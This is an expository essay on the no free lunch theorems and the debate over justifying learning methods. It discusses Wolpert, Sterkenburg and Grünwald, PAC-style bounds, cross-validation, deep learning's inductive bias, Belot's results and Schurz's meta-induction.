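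Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, objects that this result comes from requiring functions to be measurable, which roughly means that statements about areas and probabilities make sense for them. Rearranging the points of a line can turn a simple step function into one with no well-defined area under it, so a set of measurable functions can't be closed under rearrangement unless all of them are constant almost everywhere. Vose calls the requirement artificial, and with Jonathan Rowe and Alden Wright had already extended the theorem to spaces of any kind by dropping it. Both sides have the mathematics right, but it's hard to think of a quantity anyone would want to optimise that isn't measurable, so Auger and Teytaud's conclusion seems more relevant in practice. However, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) observe in *From Performance to Understanding* that continuous functions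 are too broad a class for continuity alone to offer much guidance in choosing a method.

Everitt and colleagues replace the even average with one that weights each function by about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the function. A function with a single 1 at the first point has a very short program, while one with a single 1 at an arbitrary point usually needs a longer program. These functions are reshufflings of each other but have different weights, so on large enough spaces the methods no longer perform equally well on average. Everitt and colleagues prove that this also holds for the number of tries needed to find the maximum.

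The advantage is limited, though. Functions with a single 1, called needles in a haystack, are all fairly simple. On a million points, locating the needle takes about 20 bits, while describing a typical yes/no function takes about a million. Together the needles have at least a fixed share of the total weight, however large the space becomes, and averaged evenly over the needles, every method has to try about half the points. So for every method, the expected number of tries grows in proportion to the size of the space. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. For a method whose program is 100 bits long, the guaranteed minimum may be only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the number of points, which leaves room for large differences in practice.

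### A reported violation

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, studied all 16 functions with values 0 and 1 on four points, and all 24 fixed orders of trying those points. The goal was to find a 0. Every order needed 30 tries in total over the 16 functions, as the theorem requires. Sroka then built two more benchmarks by adding and subtracting the original functions, and reports that the orders no longer tied. Mean efficiency, which runs from 1 for success at the first try to 0 for success at the last, was 0.326 lower on one new benchmark and 0.335 lower on the other than on the original. An analysis of variance found the difference between benchmarks highly significant (F = 110.68).

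That analysis compares benchmarks with each other, whereas the theorem compares methods on the same benchmark and doesn't imply that all benchmarks are equally hard. The new scores are also doubtful. Sroka keeps only sums and differences whose values are still 0 or 1, and every such function on four points is already among the original 16. For example, function 14 is the sum of functions 5 and 10, yet Sroka reports that one of the orders needs four tries on function 14 but three on the sum. Both scores can't be right, because they are for the same function. Sroka probably got the three by adding the one try that this order needs on function 5 to the two that it needs on function 10. If the other scores were calculated in the same way, the violation comes from the scoring.

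Sroka also ran simulations on larger problems, allowing four tries per search. On the largest, with n = 100, the gap between the best and worst orders was 6.3%, 12.6% and 19.4% for three kinds of function. But these figures come from only three orders and one function of each kind, and on any single function some orders will do better than others by chance. If the modified benchmarks were open sets, as Sroka says in one place and denies in others, the sharpened theorem would predict differences between orders.

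### What bears on deep learning

Gradient descent has more information than the black-box search in the theorem. In black-box optimisation, as Alabert and colleagues describe it, the searcher has no formula or derivatives and can only ask for the value at a chosen point. Gradient descent has the formula for the loss and uses its slopes. With a million weights, estimating those slopes by trying out small changes would take a million extra evaluations per step. The set of possible loss functions is also far from closed under reshuffling of the points, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes the loss only a little, and reshuffling would destroy that pattern. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect gradient descent to do as badly as random guessing, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent does well.

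Some newer methods use a language model to direct the search. In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026), a language model proposes the structure of a solution and a conventional solver tunes the numbers in it. The paper says this method falls outside the black-box setting, partly because the model receives detailed feedback as well as values, and partly because it brings knowledge from its training. The feedback does put the method outside that setting, but the knowledge does not, because it only changes the rule for picking the next point, and the theorem covers every such rule. That knowledge helps if the new problem resembles the training material. The paper predicts that its method will only match other methods on some kinds of problem, including those where tuning the numbers adds little.

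Hyperparameter tuning is closer to the setting of the theorem. Hyperparameters are the settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust, such as its step size or the number of layers in the network. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) notes that the common tuning methods treat a model's score as a black-box function of its settings, and that each evaluation often requires a computationally heavy training run. One of these methods, Bayesian optimisation, fits a model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. If every possible pattern of scores were equally likely, it would do no better than picking settings at random, even after trial runs, because the scores of twenty trained networks would carry no information about the score of a twenty-first with different settings.

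In practice, nearby step sizes usually give similar scores, so tuners can use the scores they have seen to choose which step sizes to try next. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) belongs to a line of research that instead assumes the problems in a given application all come from one unknown distribution. Tuning can then be treated as learning from a sample of those problems.

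Finding a low training loss also differs from predicting well on new cases. As Wolpert notes, a search only has to find where a function is lowest, while a learner has to estimate the whole function. Training a network involves both, since it searches over weights to learn a function of the inputs.

Predicting a function's values can be easy when searching for a 1 is hard, and vice versa. Suppose a function is 1 at one of a million points and 0 at the rest. The rule "always 0" is wrong at only one point, but finding that point takes about 500,000 tries on average. If coin tosses decide the values instead, a search finds a 1 within ten tries with a probability of 99.9%, but no rule can be expected to get more than half of the untried points right.

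## The view that no method can be vouched for without assumptions

Sceptics use the theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee, before seeing any data, that a neural network will do well on them. Wolpert made the point about networks in particular a few years before the first no free lunch papers. Back-propagation is the standard way of computing the gradient when training a network, and according to Wolpert, anyone who uses it is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe. Applied to deep learning, the argument runs as follows:

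1. A guarantee that somebody makes before any data must hold for whatever source the data turn out to come from.
2. If nothing restricts the possible sources, no learner beats chance on unseen inputs on average over all target functions. So no learner beats chance on every one of them.
3. A network large enough to approximate any function doesn't restrict the sources by itself.
4. Someone who knows only that the learner is such a network therefore can't guarantee that it will beat chance on unseen inputs.

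The averaging in step 2 is just a way of finding a bad case. The argument requires only that this bad target function be possible, not that all target functions be equally likely.

Step 3 allows that networks have an inductive bias. Gradient descent reaches some of the rules that fit the examples more easily than others, so training favors some rules even if the network's hypothesis class contains every rule. But this bias is a fact about the learner, and the guarantee requires a fact about the source of the data. A smaller class wouldn't supply one either, since a learner limited to straight lines may still be given data that follow a curve. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as a choice between two partial guarantees. With a small class, one can prove that the error on fresh data will be close to the training error, but both may be high. With a class that contains every rule and a ranking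 of those rules, some rule will fit, but it will do well on fresh data only if the ranking happens to suit the problem.

The four steps rule out a proof, not a forecast based on how networks have done on similar data.

### Can past success show which problems to expect?

According to Wolpert, a central assumption of the scientific method is that whichever theory best predicts one new experiment will probably also best predict the next. Trusting cross-validation requires a similar assumption about how the candidate methods relate to the problems they will face, and Wolpert notes that nobody has formalised it.

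To show that expecting past success to continue is an assumption, Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design a search method for every problem they receive. Smith's methods have usually done better. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another that Jones will win from now on. Both observers are learners, with problems as inputs and the winner's name as the label, so the theorem covers them too. If ten problems are still to come, there are 1,024 possible records of who wins them, and Smith wins five on average across these records, even if Jones proposes random search every time. A benchmark like the one Jiang and colleagues ran is the same kind of record, with each table as one example.

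Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version. They even assume that every past problem has revealed its whole target function, without noise. In the oatmeal example, the eater visits ten kitchens, each with one of the 256 possible target functions, and learns the whole function for each of the first eight. That leaves 256² = 65,536 possibilities for the last two. Each of the 256 functions belongs to the ninth kitchen in exactly 256 of these, even if the first eight kitchens all had the same function. In general, with N problems, n inputs and k labels, the problems after the first m can turn out in k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ ways, and each candidate for the next problem occurs in k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of them.

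To prove this, we number the 256 functions, so that a history of kitchens becomes a function from kitchens to numbers. The ordinary counting theorem then applies, with the ten kitchens as inputs and the 256 numbers as labels.

Evolution doesn't remove the need for assumptions, even after billions of years of selection. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day brings one number, and a creature survives if its function returns that same number. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, which leaves one creature in 6,859 alive. If all functions were equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the survivors gets through the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first. Past survival makes a creature more likely to survive new inputs only if some functions were more common than others at the start. In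 real biology some probably were, because functions that a simple circuit can compute turn up more often than others.

The eater can learn from experience with only a very small departure from equal weights. Suppose the eater starts by giving a one-in-a-million chance to the idea that all kitchens share the same recipes, and otherwise treats the kitchens as unrelated. Each further kitchen that matches the first is 256 times likelier if the recipes are shared, so after four matching kitchens, including the first, the odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of sharing. But the idea "the same for four kitchens, then the opposite" fits those kitchens equally well. If the eater had also given that idea a one-in-a-million chance, the two would now be equally likely, and the fifth kitchen would be a toss-up. Evidence can make an initially unlikely idea nearly certain, but it can't change the relative odds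 of ideas that have made the same predictions so far.

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove a limit on learning from past problems, and their proof doesn't average over anything. The learner has datasets from many related tasks and must do well on one of them. They assume that the same rule is best for every task, so the only difficulty is that some tasks are more informative than others. The proof uses just two inputs, and only one has a label in doubt. That input appears more often, and with a more reliable label, in "fair" tasks than in "noisy" ones. With one choice of the constants, it makes up 20% of the examples in a fair task and its label is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 2% and 50.25% in a noisy task.

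A learner that knows how closely each task relates to the target can pool the useful ones and reach the best possible rate of improvement. Hanneke and Xu prove that no method using the data alone can match this rate in every case, however many examples there are per task. In 2022 Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe had proved a similar result only for small datasets, with at most two examples per task in the middle of their range of noise conditions.

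This result is milder than the one about kitchens, because the learner still learns, but more slowly than a better-informed one. The proof also needs the number of tasks to grow exponentially with the number of examples in each, so it doesn't apply to a company with fifty tables of ten thousand rows. Hanneke and Xu conclude that a uniformly better method has to use outside information, such as which datasets are less contaminated.

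### Are equal weights neutral?

The results about professors, kitchens and creatures all give equal weight to every possibility, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this. Equal weights make the examples useless for predicting unseen inputs, so using them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which is why all learners then do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who complained in 1950 that anyone who adopts this kind of weighting has decided not to learn from experience.

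Giving every possible labeling equal weight is also a strong assumption about the world. With 1,000 inputs and two labels, it implies a chance of less than one in a billion that either label covers 60% or more of the inputs. Someone who held this assumption would be almost certain, before seeing any data, that no kitchen makes good oatmeal at least 60% of the time.

The eater could also apply equal weights differently, by treating every proportion of tasty bowls as equally likely instead of every sequence of verdicts. After six bad bowls in a row, the chance that the next is bad would then be 7/8 instead of 1/2. Wolpert takes Schurz to be recommending this second weighting, though Schurz denies it. Wolpert argues that physics contradicts the weighting, because physicists correctly predict the behaviour of large collections of tiny magnets by giving equal weight to every arrangement, not to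 every proportion pointing up. This example supports his argument less than it seems to, because physicists give equal weight only to arrangements with the same total energy. If neighbouring magnets tend to line up, most of the low-energy arrangements have neighbours pointing the same way, so you can learn something about the next magnet by measuring one.

Wolpert's main answer is that the theorems don't depend on giving every target function equal weight. A prior is a set of probabilities for the target functions, and Wolpert considers the average over all possible priors. If one learner beats another on some set of priors, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Wolpert calls this the main message of the theorems, and calls the question of whether equal weights work against learning "irrelevant". To justify a particular method, its user therefore has to show that the real prior favors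 that method, and showing that the prior is uneven isn't enough.

This is correct, but the proof shows that it adds little to the original theorem. Suppose there are only two target functions, with probabilities p and 1 − p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 counts equally, each function has a probability of 1/2 on average. By the same symmetry, averaging over all priors for any number of functions gives every function the same total weight, and the original theorem then applies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same objection applies one level up, because nobody has explained why all priors should count equally. They report that Wolpert answers this kind of objection by saying that the mathematics gives the same result again. It would do so at every level, so going up a level can't settle the matter.

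The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Wolpert wrote in 1996 that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the real prior suits it. Many critics accepted this. For example, Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost answered in 2005 that machine learning rests on a weak assumption, that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible ones. They said it sometimes also rests on a strong one, that people know roughly how real problems are distributed. Wolpert would accept the weak assumption, but it isn't enough to choose a method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked Wolpert to justify averaging evenly over all possible problems.

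Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question what it could mean for a learning problem to have a probability. If the probability is a degree of belief, then equal weights are one choice among many, and statisticians and philosophers long ago gave up the idea that equal weights express pure ignorance. Wolpert seems to mean an objective chance, which someone with enough knowledge of physics and human psychology could in principle calculate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think that learning problems arise by such chances, let alone by equal ones. Wolpert calls it a "category error" to read any belief about the world into the theorems.

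Whatever one thinks of averages, anyone who promises before seeing the data that a network will do well has to say what they are assuming, because a single possible bad case defeats an unconditional promise. The claim that all methods are equally good does depend on averages, since it needs the even average to describe our world. Wolpert doesn't think it does, and says that some methods tend to perform better in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection therefore defeats the claim that all methods are equal but not the four-step argument. They keep the textbook kind of theorem, which uses no average, and conclude from it that any fixed procedure for turning data into predictions needs a bias, which will be wrong in some situations.

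### A test for explanations

An explanation of why a method works is wrong or incomplete if it assumes nothing about the target function, because it would apply equally well to targets on which the method fails. This quick test, known as the No Free Lunch Razor, follows from the need for a bias.

The common explanation that deep learning works because neural networks can approximate any function fails the test. The approximation theorem explains why a large enough network can represent the right rule. But the same network can also represent every wrong rule that fits the examples, and the theorem doesn't explain why training finds a good one. Other methods can approximate any function too. A kernel method predicts a new input's label from the labels of similar training inputs, using a function called a kernel to score similarity. With some common kernels it has the same power as a network,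 but it does much worse on many tasks. Even a table that stores the training labels and answers at random elsewhere can represent any function on a finite set of inputs, once it has seen them all.

An explanation can pass the test by naming a property of the data. For example, certain networks might work on photographs because nearby pixels tend to belong to the same object and these networks combine nearby pixels first. Alexander and colleagues' theorem about entanglement also has this form, since it ties the success of a type of network to a property of the source. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, because the data at hand may lack the property or the property may not be what makes the network succeed.

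Without assuming something about what human values are like, nobody can guarantee that an AI system trained on examples of human judgements will extend them correctly to new situations. The same limit applies to sorting photographs, which programs do well, so the theorems don't show that an AI system can't learn human values.

The test is meant for explanations of low error. Applied to other statements about learning, it would wrongly reject some true ones. If a hypothesis class is small and the examples are independent draws from one source, the chosen rule's error on fresh draws will probably be close to its training error. This statement needs no assumption about the target function because it doesn't imply that either error will be low.

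## The view that guarantees hold relative to a chosen hypothesis class

Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, offers many guarantees that seem to conflict with the no free lunch theorems. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents many such guarantees and also explains that no classifier beats random guessing on average over all distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the two are compatible once we consider what a learner takes as input.

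In the theorems, a learner takes only data, but many standard methods also need a hypothesis class. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes, so someone must first supply the rules to pick from. Cross-validation needs a list of candidates, and a Bayesian statistician needs a set of hypotheses with starting weights. The phone company gets one data-only learner if it gives empirical risk minimisation all decision trees of depth four, and another if it supplies all straight-line cutoffs. The theorems apply to each of these learners, but not to the method without a class, which doesn't yet turn data into a rule.

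On this view, the user's assumptions go into the method's second input, the hypothesis class. Choosing a class for the fewest-mistakes method means assuming that some rule in the class has a low enough risk to be useful. Bayesian methods usually make the stronger assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is true but one would predict well, a Bayesian learner can fail to settle on that one however much data it gets.

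Philosophers had made a similar argument against Hume, who took every inductive inference to rest on the principle that nature is uniform. Elliott Sober replied in 1988 that every inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one, just as every customer has a phone number but not the same number. The phone company only has to believe that its hypothesis class contains a decent rule for its own customers, not that the world is suited to learning in general.

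### The guarantee for a finite class

Suppose the class contains N rules, the data are n independent draws from one source, and the learner returns the rule with the fewest training mistakes.

1. Take one rule, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, its training error differs from its risk by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the N rules is at most N times as large.
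3. Set 2N·e^(−2nt²) equal to a small number δ and solve for t, which gives t = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's training error is within t of its risk.
4. In that case the returned rule's risk is at most t above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most t above the best rule's risk.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

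risk of the returned rule ≤ lowest risk in the class + 2√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With a million rules, 10,000 rows and δ = 5%, the last term is 5.9 percentage points. If the best rule in the class is wrong about 8% of customers, then for at least 95% of samples the company will end up with a rule that is wrong about at most 13.9%. With a trillion rules the term rises only to 7.9 points, because the formula uses the logarithm of N. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a version for the average over samples, where the extra term is √(ln N / 2n), or 2.6 points for a million rules.

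The steps assume nothing about how labels depend on inputs, and N, n and δ are all known before any data arrive. The company can therefore prove in advance that it will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, but not that this hypothesis will predict well.

The formula also gives no useful guarantee when the class is unrestricted. A domain of M inputs has 2ᴹ yes/no functions, so if the class contains them all, the average version becomes √(0.35 M/n). This falls below 50% only when there are more than about 1.4 times as many examples as possible inputs, so the bound guarantees nothing in the cases that the textbook no free lunch theorem covers.

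For many infinite classes, a similar guarantee holds with the logarithm of N replaced by the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class is.

### How both results can be true

The textbook theorem shows that every learner fails on some source where another learner succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's successful learner is again the fewest-mistakes method, with a class that contains the right rule for that source. This class must differ from the failing learner's, because the guarantee prevents a learner from doing much worse than any other that picks from the same class.

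The average theorem is harder to reconcile with the guarantee. Whatever the source, the fewest-mistakes method ends up close to the best rule in the class. The same mathematics, reversed, shows that a method that picks the rule with the *most* training mistakes ends up close to the worst. Yet Wolpert's theorem gives both methods an average off-training-set error of 1/2.

Wolpert explained the apparent conflict between the no-free-lunch theorems and learning guarantees by the difference between off-training-set error and ordinary risk. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the two measures are nearly equal in a table with many columns, so the difference can't fully explain the conflict.

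Their explanation is that the best and the worst rule are equally bad when averaged uniformly over all possible labelings. With 40 yes/no columns there are about a trillion possible rows. If a coin toss decides each row's label, even the best of a million rules fixed in advance will almost certainly be right on less than 50.001% of them, so coming close to the best rule is practically no better than guessing.

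On some individual sources, the opposite method beats a coin toss and the fewest-mistakes method doesn't. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this can happen only if every rule in the class has a risk between about 47.4% and 52.6%. A company with such a class would do better to look for another class than to change how it picks a rule from this one.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert started a long argument by claiming that anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the worst held-out score, does as well on average as cross-validation. *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation* (Zhu and Rohwer, 1996) used numerical examples to show that the rule that no method suits every problem also applies to cross-validation, which many people had regarded as an exception. *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation* (Goutte, 1997) replied that a stricter use of cross-validation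 gives the expected results on simple examples. *On Cross Validation for Model Selection* (Rivals and Personnaz, 1999) reported that cross-validation is worse than classic statistical tests at choosing among linear models, and recommended the tests for nonlinear models too.

None of these notes establishes whether cross-validation is better justified than its opposite, picking the model with the worst score. A method can perform worse than a statistical test and still be far more sensible than that.

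Sterkenburg and Grünwald address that question with a bound. In the simplest version, m candidate learners train on the first half of n examples, and the one with the fewest mistakes on the second half wins. On average over samples,

risk of the winner ≤ lowest average risk among the candidates + √(ln m / n).

Trying all 16 methods in the benchmark of Erickson and colleagues with 201 settings each gives 3,216 candidates. With 10,000 rows, the extra term is then 2.8 percentage points. If there are instead only three candidates, with average risks of 8%, 12% and 30%, cross-validation has an average risk of at most about 9%, and anti-cross-validation has an average risk of at least about 29%.

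The bound compares the winner with candidates trained on only half the data, so it doesn't account for any improvement from training on the other half. It also weakens when there are too many candidates. If they are all the possible selections from 1,000 columns, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them and the extra term is 26 points. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that cross-validation can do badly in such cases. But they state a condition under which it beats its opposite, and they can't imagine one under which anyone could prove an interesting guarantee for the opposite.

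The guarantee doesn't refute Wolpert, because they fix different things. The guarantee holds for any one source, on average over the samples drawn from it. Wolpert fixes one sample and averages over all the targets that could have produced it. Under that average, a good held-out score can only be luck, and the luck may have to be extraordinary. For example, if the winning candidate makes 400 mistakes on 5,000 held-out rows, that count is 59 standard deviations below the 2,500 expected from coin-toss labels.

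Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that trusting held-out scores involves a kind of bias, since it assumes that the evidence isn't misleading, but they say this bias follows from the assumption of independent draws from one source. If next year's customers come from a different source, the bound no longer applies, and the candidate that did worst on last year's data might do best on next year's.

### Which class?

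The guarantee doesn't determine which class to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two classes of 361 rules each on the numbers 0 to 18, the straight lines ax + b and the cubics x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Only one rule in each class fits the three examples. These are the line f₁(x) = x and the cubic f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which give different outputs for the input 0.

The formula depends on a finite class only through its size, so it gives the same bound for both classes. With three examples, the average version bounds the extra error at 99 percentage points, which is useless for both. With 300 independent draws, the bound is 10 points. Suppose the truth is f₁ and all 19 inputs are equally likely. The best straight line is perfect, so a learner with that class has an average risk of at most 10%. The best cubic in the other class matches f₁ on only three inputs and is wrong on the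 other 16, or 84%, so the guarantee for that class is only that the average risk is at most 94%. Both guarantees are true, and the figures would be swapped if the truth were f₂.

A fourth input labelled by f₁ would rule out the whole second class, because no cubic in it agrees with f₁ on more than three inputs. But adding a fourth bracket to f₂ then gives a new class of 361 rules, one of which fits all four points. This can be repeated until 18 of the 19 inputs are known.

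Ebtekar and colleagues show that the VC dimension also depends only on the size of a class of yes/no rules, not on how simple any single rule is. Reversing every rule's answer on any fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged, because the new class can label the same sets of inputs in every possible way. For example, straight-line cutoffs come with the same guarantee as those cutoffs with their answers flipped on a random half of all customers.

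This limits how far learning theory can justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) builds a "core argument" for simplicity on the guarantee for the fewest-mistakes method, and describes the result as a qualified justification. A later paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026), extends the argument to regularization, which accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule. Sterkenburg treats the dependence on a chosen class as a challenge to any non-circular justification. The argument gives a reason to prefer a small class, but this doesn't favor lines over cubics, since a class of 361 cubics is as small as a class of 361 lines.

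The company could defend its hypothesis class by pointing to earlier data, but that defence is another inductive inference with its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect this chain of justifications to soon reach beliefs that nobody formed by running a learning method, where it becomes Hume's original problem of induction. They claim that the theorems don't make that problem worse, though they don't claim to solve it.

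### What class does a deep network bring?

Someone who trains a neural network in effect supplies a class, the set of all rules that the network can compute with some setting of its weights. The class is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 32 million settings. With 50,000 training examples, the average version of the formula allows an extra error of about 1,490 percentage points, although no error can exceed 100 percent. Reducing this to 10 points would take over a billion examples.

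The VC dimension also can't explain why a network generalises on some datasets and not others. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit training images with random labels, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, so it is the same in both cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that deep learning fits their scheme badly. Many settings of a network's weights make no training mistakes, so "pick the rule with the fewest mistakes" doesn't single one out. The result depends on gradient descent, which tends to find settings that still work after heavy rounding and so have short descriptions. The bias comes from the network and the training procedure together, and nobody specifies it as an input.

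Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that a large class was never the problem. Instead of forbidding rules, a learner can allow them all and prefer some to others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty

γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1,

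where w₀, w₁ and so on are the coefficients. High powers cost more, so the curve uses them only when the data demand it. Wilson fitted this polynomial, an unpenalised one of the same degree and a simple quadratic to three problems of varying complexity. At every sample size, the penalised polynomial did as well as the other two or better.

Such preferences come with a guarantee too. Before seeing the data, give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

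risk of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If N rules have equal weights of 1/N, this is essentially the finite-class formula. With unequal weights the class can be infinite, and the only weight that affects a rule's bound is its own. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, a rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a risk at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the margin is 59 points. The bound still holds if the weights are badly chosen, but it is looser. A related family, PAC-Bayes bounds, has produced useful limits on the error of networks with millions of parameters.

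I think Wilson is right that counting parameters was the wrong way to measure a network. This reply removes the objection that a network's class is too big for any guarantee, but it doesn't establish which rules to prefer. The formula is valid whether f₁ gets a weight of 1/10 and f₂ a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or the other way round. It gives a low risk only if a rule with a large weight fits, which depends on the data. Wilson answers that networks tend to learn simple rules and real data tend to follow them, which is an empirical claim.

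### Learners that need no class

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) gives the strongest result against the idea that a learner can avoid choosing a hypothesis class by ruling nothing out. The result does not average over problems. A predictor sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and guesses each bit before it appears. It succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

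Every predictor, computable or not, succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a predictor makes no mistakes after, say, the first 500 bits, then those bits and the predictor together determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of bits, so there are only countably many successes. The set of all sequences is uncountable, so every predictor fails on uncountably many of them.

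A more lenient standard lets the predictor keep making mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero. The sequences on which it succeeds are then uncountable as well, but they still form what topologists call a meagre set. Belot explains this with a game in which two players take turns adding a block of bits to a growing sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always force the finished sequence to fall outside it. On every turn, the second player can add a block as long as the sequence so far, making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. After each of these blocks, at least half of all guesses have been wrong, so the share of mistakes never shrinks to zero.

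Every predictor also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which succeeds only where the original fails. For these two standards, reversing every guess produces such a twin. Restricting both the predictor and the sequences to what a computer can produce doesn't help much. The sequences on which the predictor succeeds and those on which it fails are then both countable, but the successes are still rare in a sense of "meagre" adapted to computation.

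A set can be rare in this sense and still have high probability. The sequences in which 1s make up half of all bits in the long run also form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. So Belot's result doesn't show that a predictor will probably fail on the sequences people care about, but it does show that a learner given no class still has something very like one, the set of sequences on which it succeeds. For example, a predictor that always continues the shortest repeating pattern consistent with the bits so far is given no class, but it succeeds on exactly the sequences that repeat. It never stops making mistakes on the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

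## The view that a general learner can be justified by comparison with its rivals

No method succeeds in every world, so a defence of any general method has to aim for less than guaranteed success. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in 1949 that induction is the best way to make successful predictions. Nature may be so disorderly that every method fails, in which case induction is no worse than the rest. If some method succeeds, Reichenbach thought, induction will too. The new aim is to do nearly as well as any rival on whatever data turn up, however well or badly the rivals do.

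Reichenbach had in mind a rule that expects future frequencies to match past ones. Schurz (2023) explains in *In Search for Optimal Methods* that the argument fails for that rule because a clairvoyant might beat it, and nobody can rule out clairvoyants in advance. Schurz instead proposes "meta-induction", which applies induction to methods rather than events. A meta-inductivist looks at the record of every available method and relies more on those that have done well. If a clairvoyant predicted better than science, the meta-inductivist would follow the clairvoyant.

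Hume had already shown that defending induction by its past success is circular. Wesley Salmon added in 1957 that someone who always expects past patterns to reverse can defend their method in the same way, by arguing that it has always failed and so should succeed next time.

### Weighting methods by past success

The simplest form of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far, and it can do much worse than the methods it copies. Suppose it chooses between methods A and B and follows A when they are tied. On day one A is wrong and B is right, so it switches to B. On day two B is wrong and A is right, which ties them again. If this pattern continues, the copier is wrong every day, even though A and B are each right half the time.

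A weighted average avoids the trap. In each round, every method gives a prediction between 0 and 1, such as the probability that today's oatmeal will be tasty. The forecaster predicts the weighted average of these numbers, and then the outcome arrives. Each method suffers a loss between 0 and 1, for example the distance between its prediction and the outcome, and the forecaster multiplies its weight by e^(−η × loss). The number η sets how quickly the weights react. With N methods and n rounds, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most

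√(n × ln N / 2).

This excess is called the regret. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the result for any convex loss, where the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most 33.9, or about 0.034 per round. If the best method has an average loss of 0.08, the forecaster's average loss is at most 0.114.

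The proof follows the total of all the weights:

1. Every weight starts at 1, so the total starts at N.
2. If the best method's total loss is B, its final weight is e^(−ηB). The final total is at least that large.
3. In each round the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8) times its old value, where a is the weighted average of the methods' losses. For a convex loss, the forecaster loses no more than a. So if the forecaster's total loss is A, the final total is at most N × e^(−ηA + nη²/8).
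4. Putting the two limits together gives A − B ≤ ln N/η + nη/8. The choice η = √(8 ln N / n) makes this as small as possible and yields the bound.

In the worked case η is about 0.136, so a method 50 points behind the leader has about a thousandth of the leader's weight.

Choosing η this way requires knowing the number of rounds. If that number is unknown, η can shrink over the rounds. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(n ln N) for that case, or 0.048 per round. Schurz states a looser bound of 0.085 per round.

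The guarantee for cross-validation looks similar, but it assumes independent draws from one source. The steps above hold wherever the outcomes come from, even if an opponent chooses them to make the forecaster fail. However, the forecaster must learn the outcome after every prediction.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, builds on this to answer Hume in two steps. First, mathematics justifies meta-induction, whatever the future holds. Second, meta-induction justifies ordinary induction, because ordinary induction has the better record so far. The argument is no longer circular, but it supports only a policy of weighting methods by their records. The bound covers the whole run of predictions and doesn't imply that the method leading after 1,000 rounds will be right in the next one.

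### Wolpert's criticism and Schurz's reply

Wolpert objects that the no free lunch theorems apply to the weighted forecaster too. Its loss, averaged evenly over all possible sequences, is 1/2 per round, the same as any other method's. Regret bounds still hold because they compare two methods on the same sequence, and methods with the same average loss can have different losses on a particular sequence.

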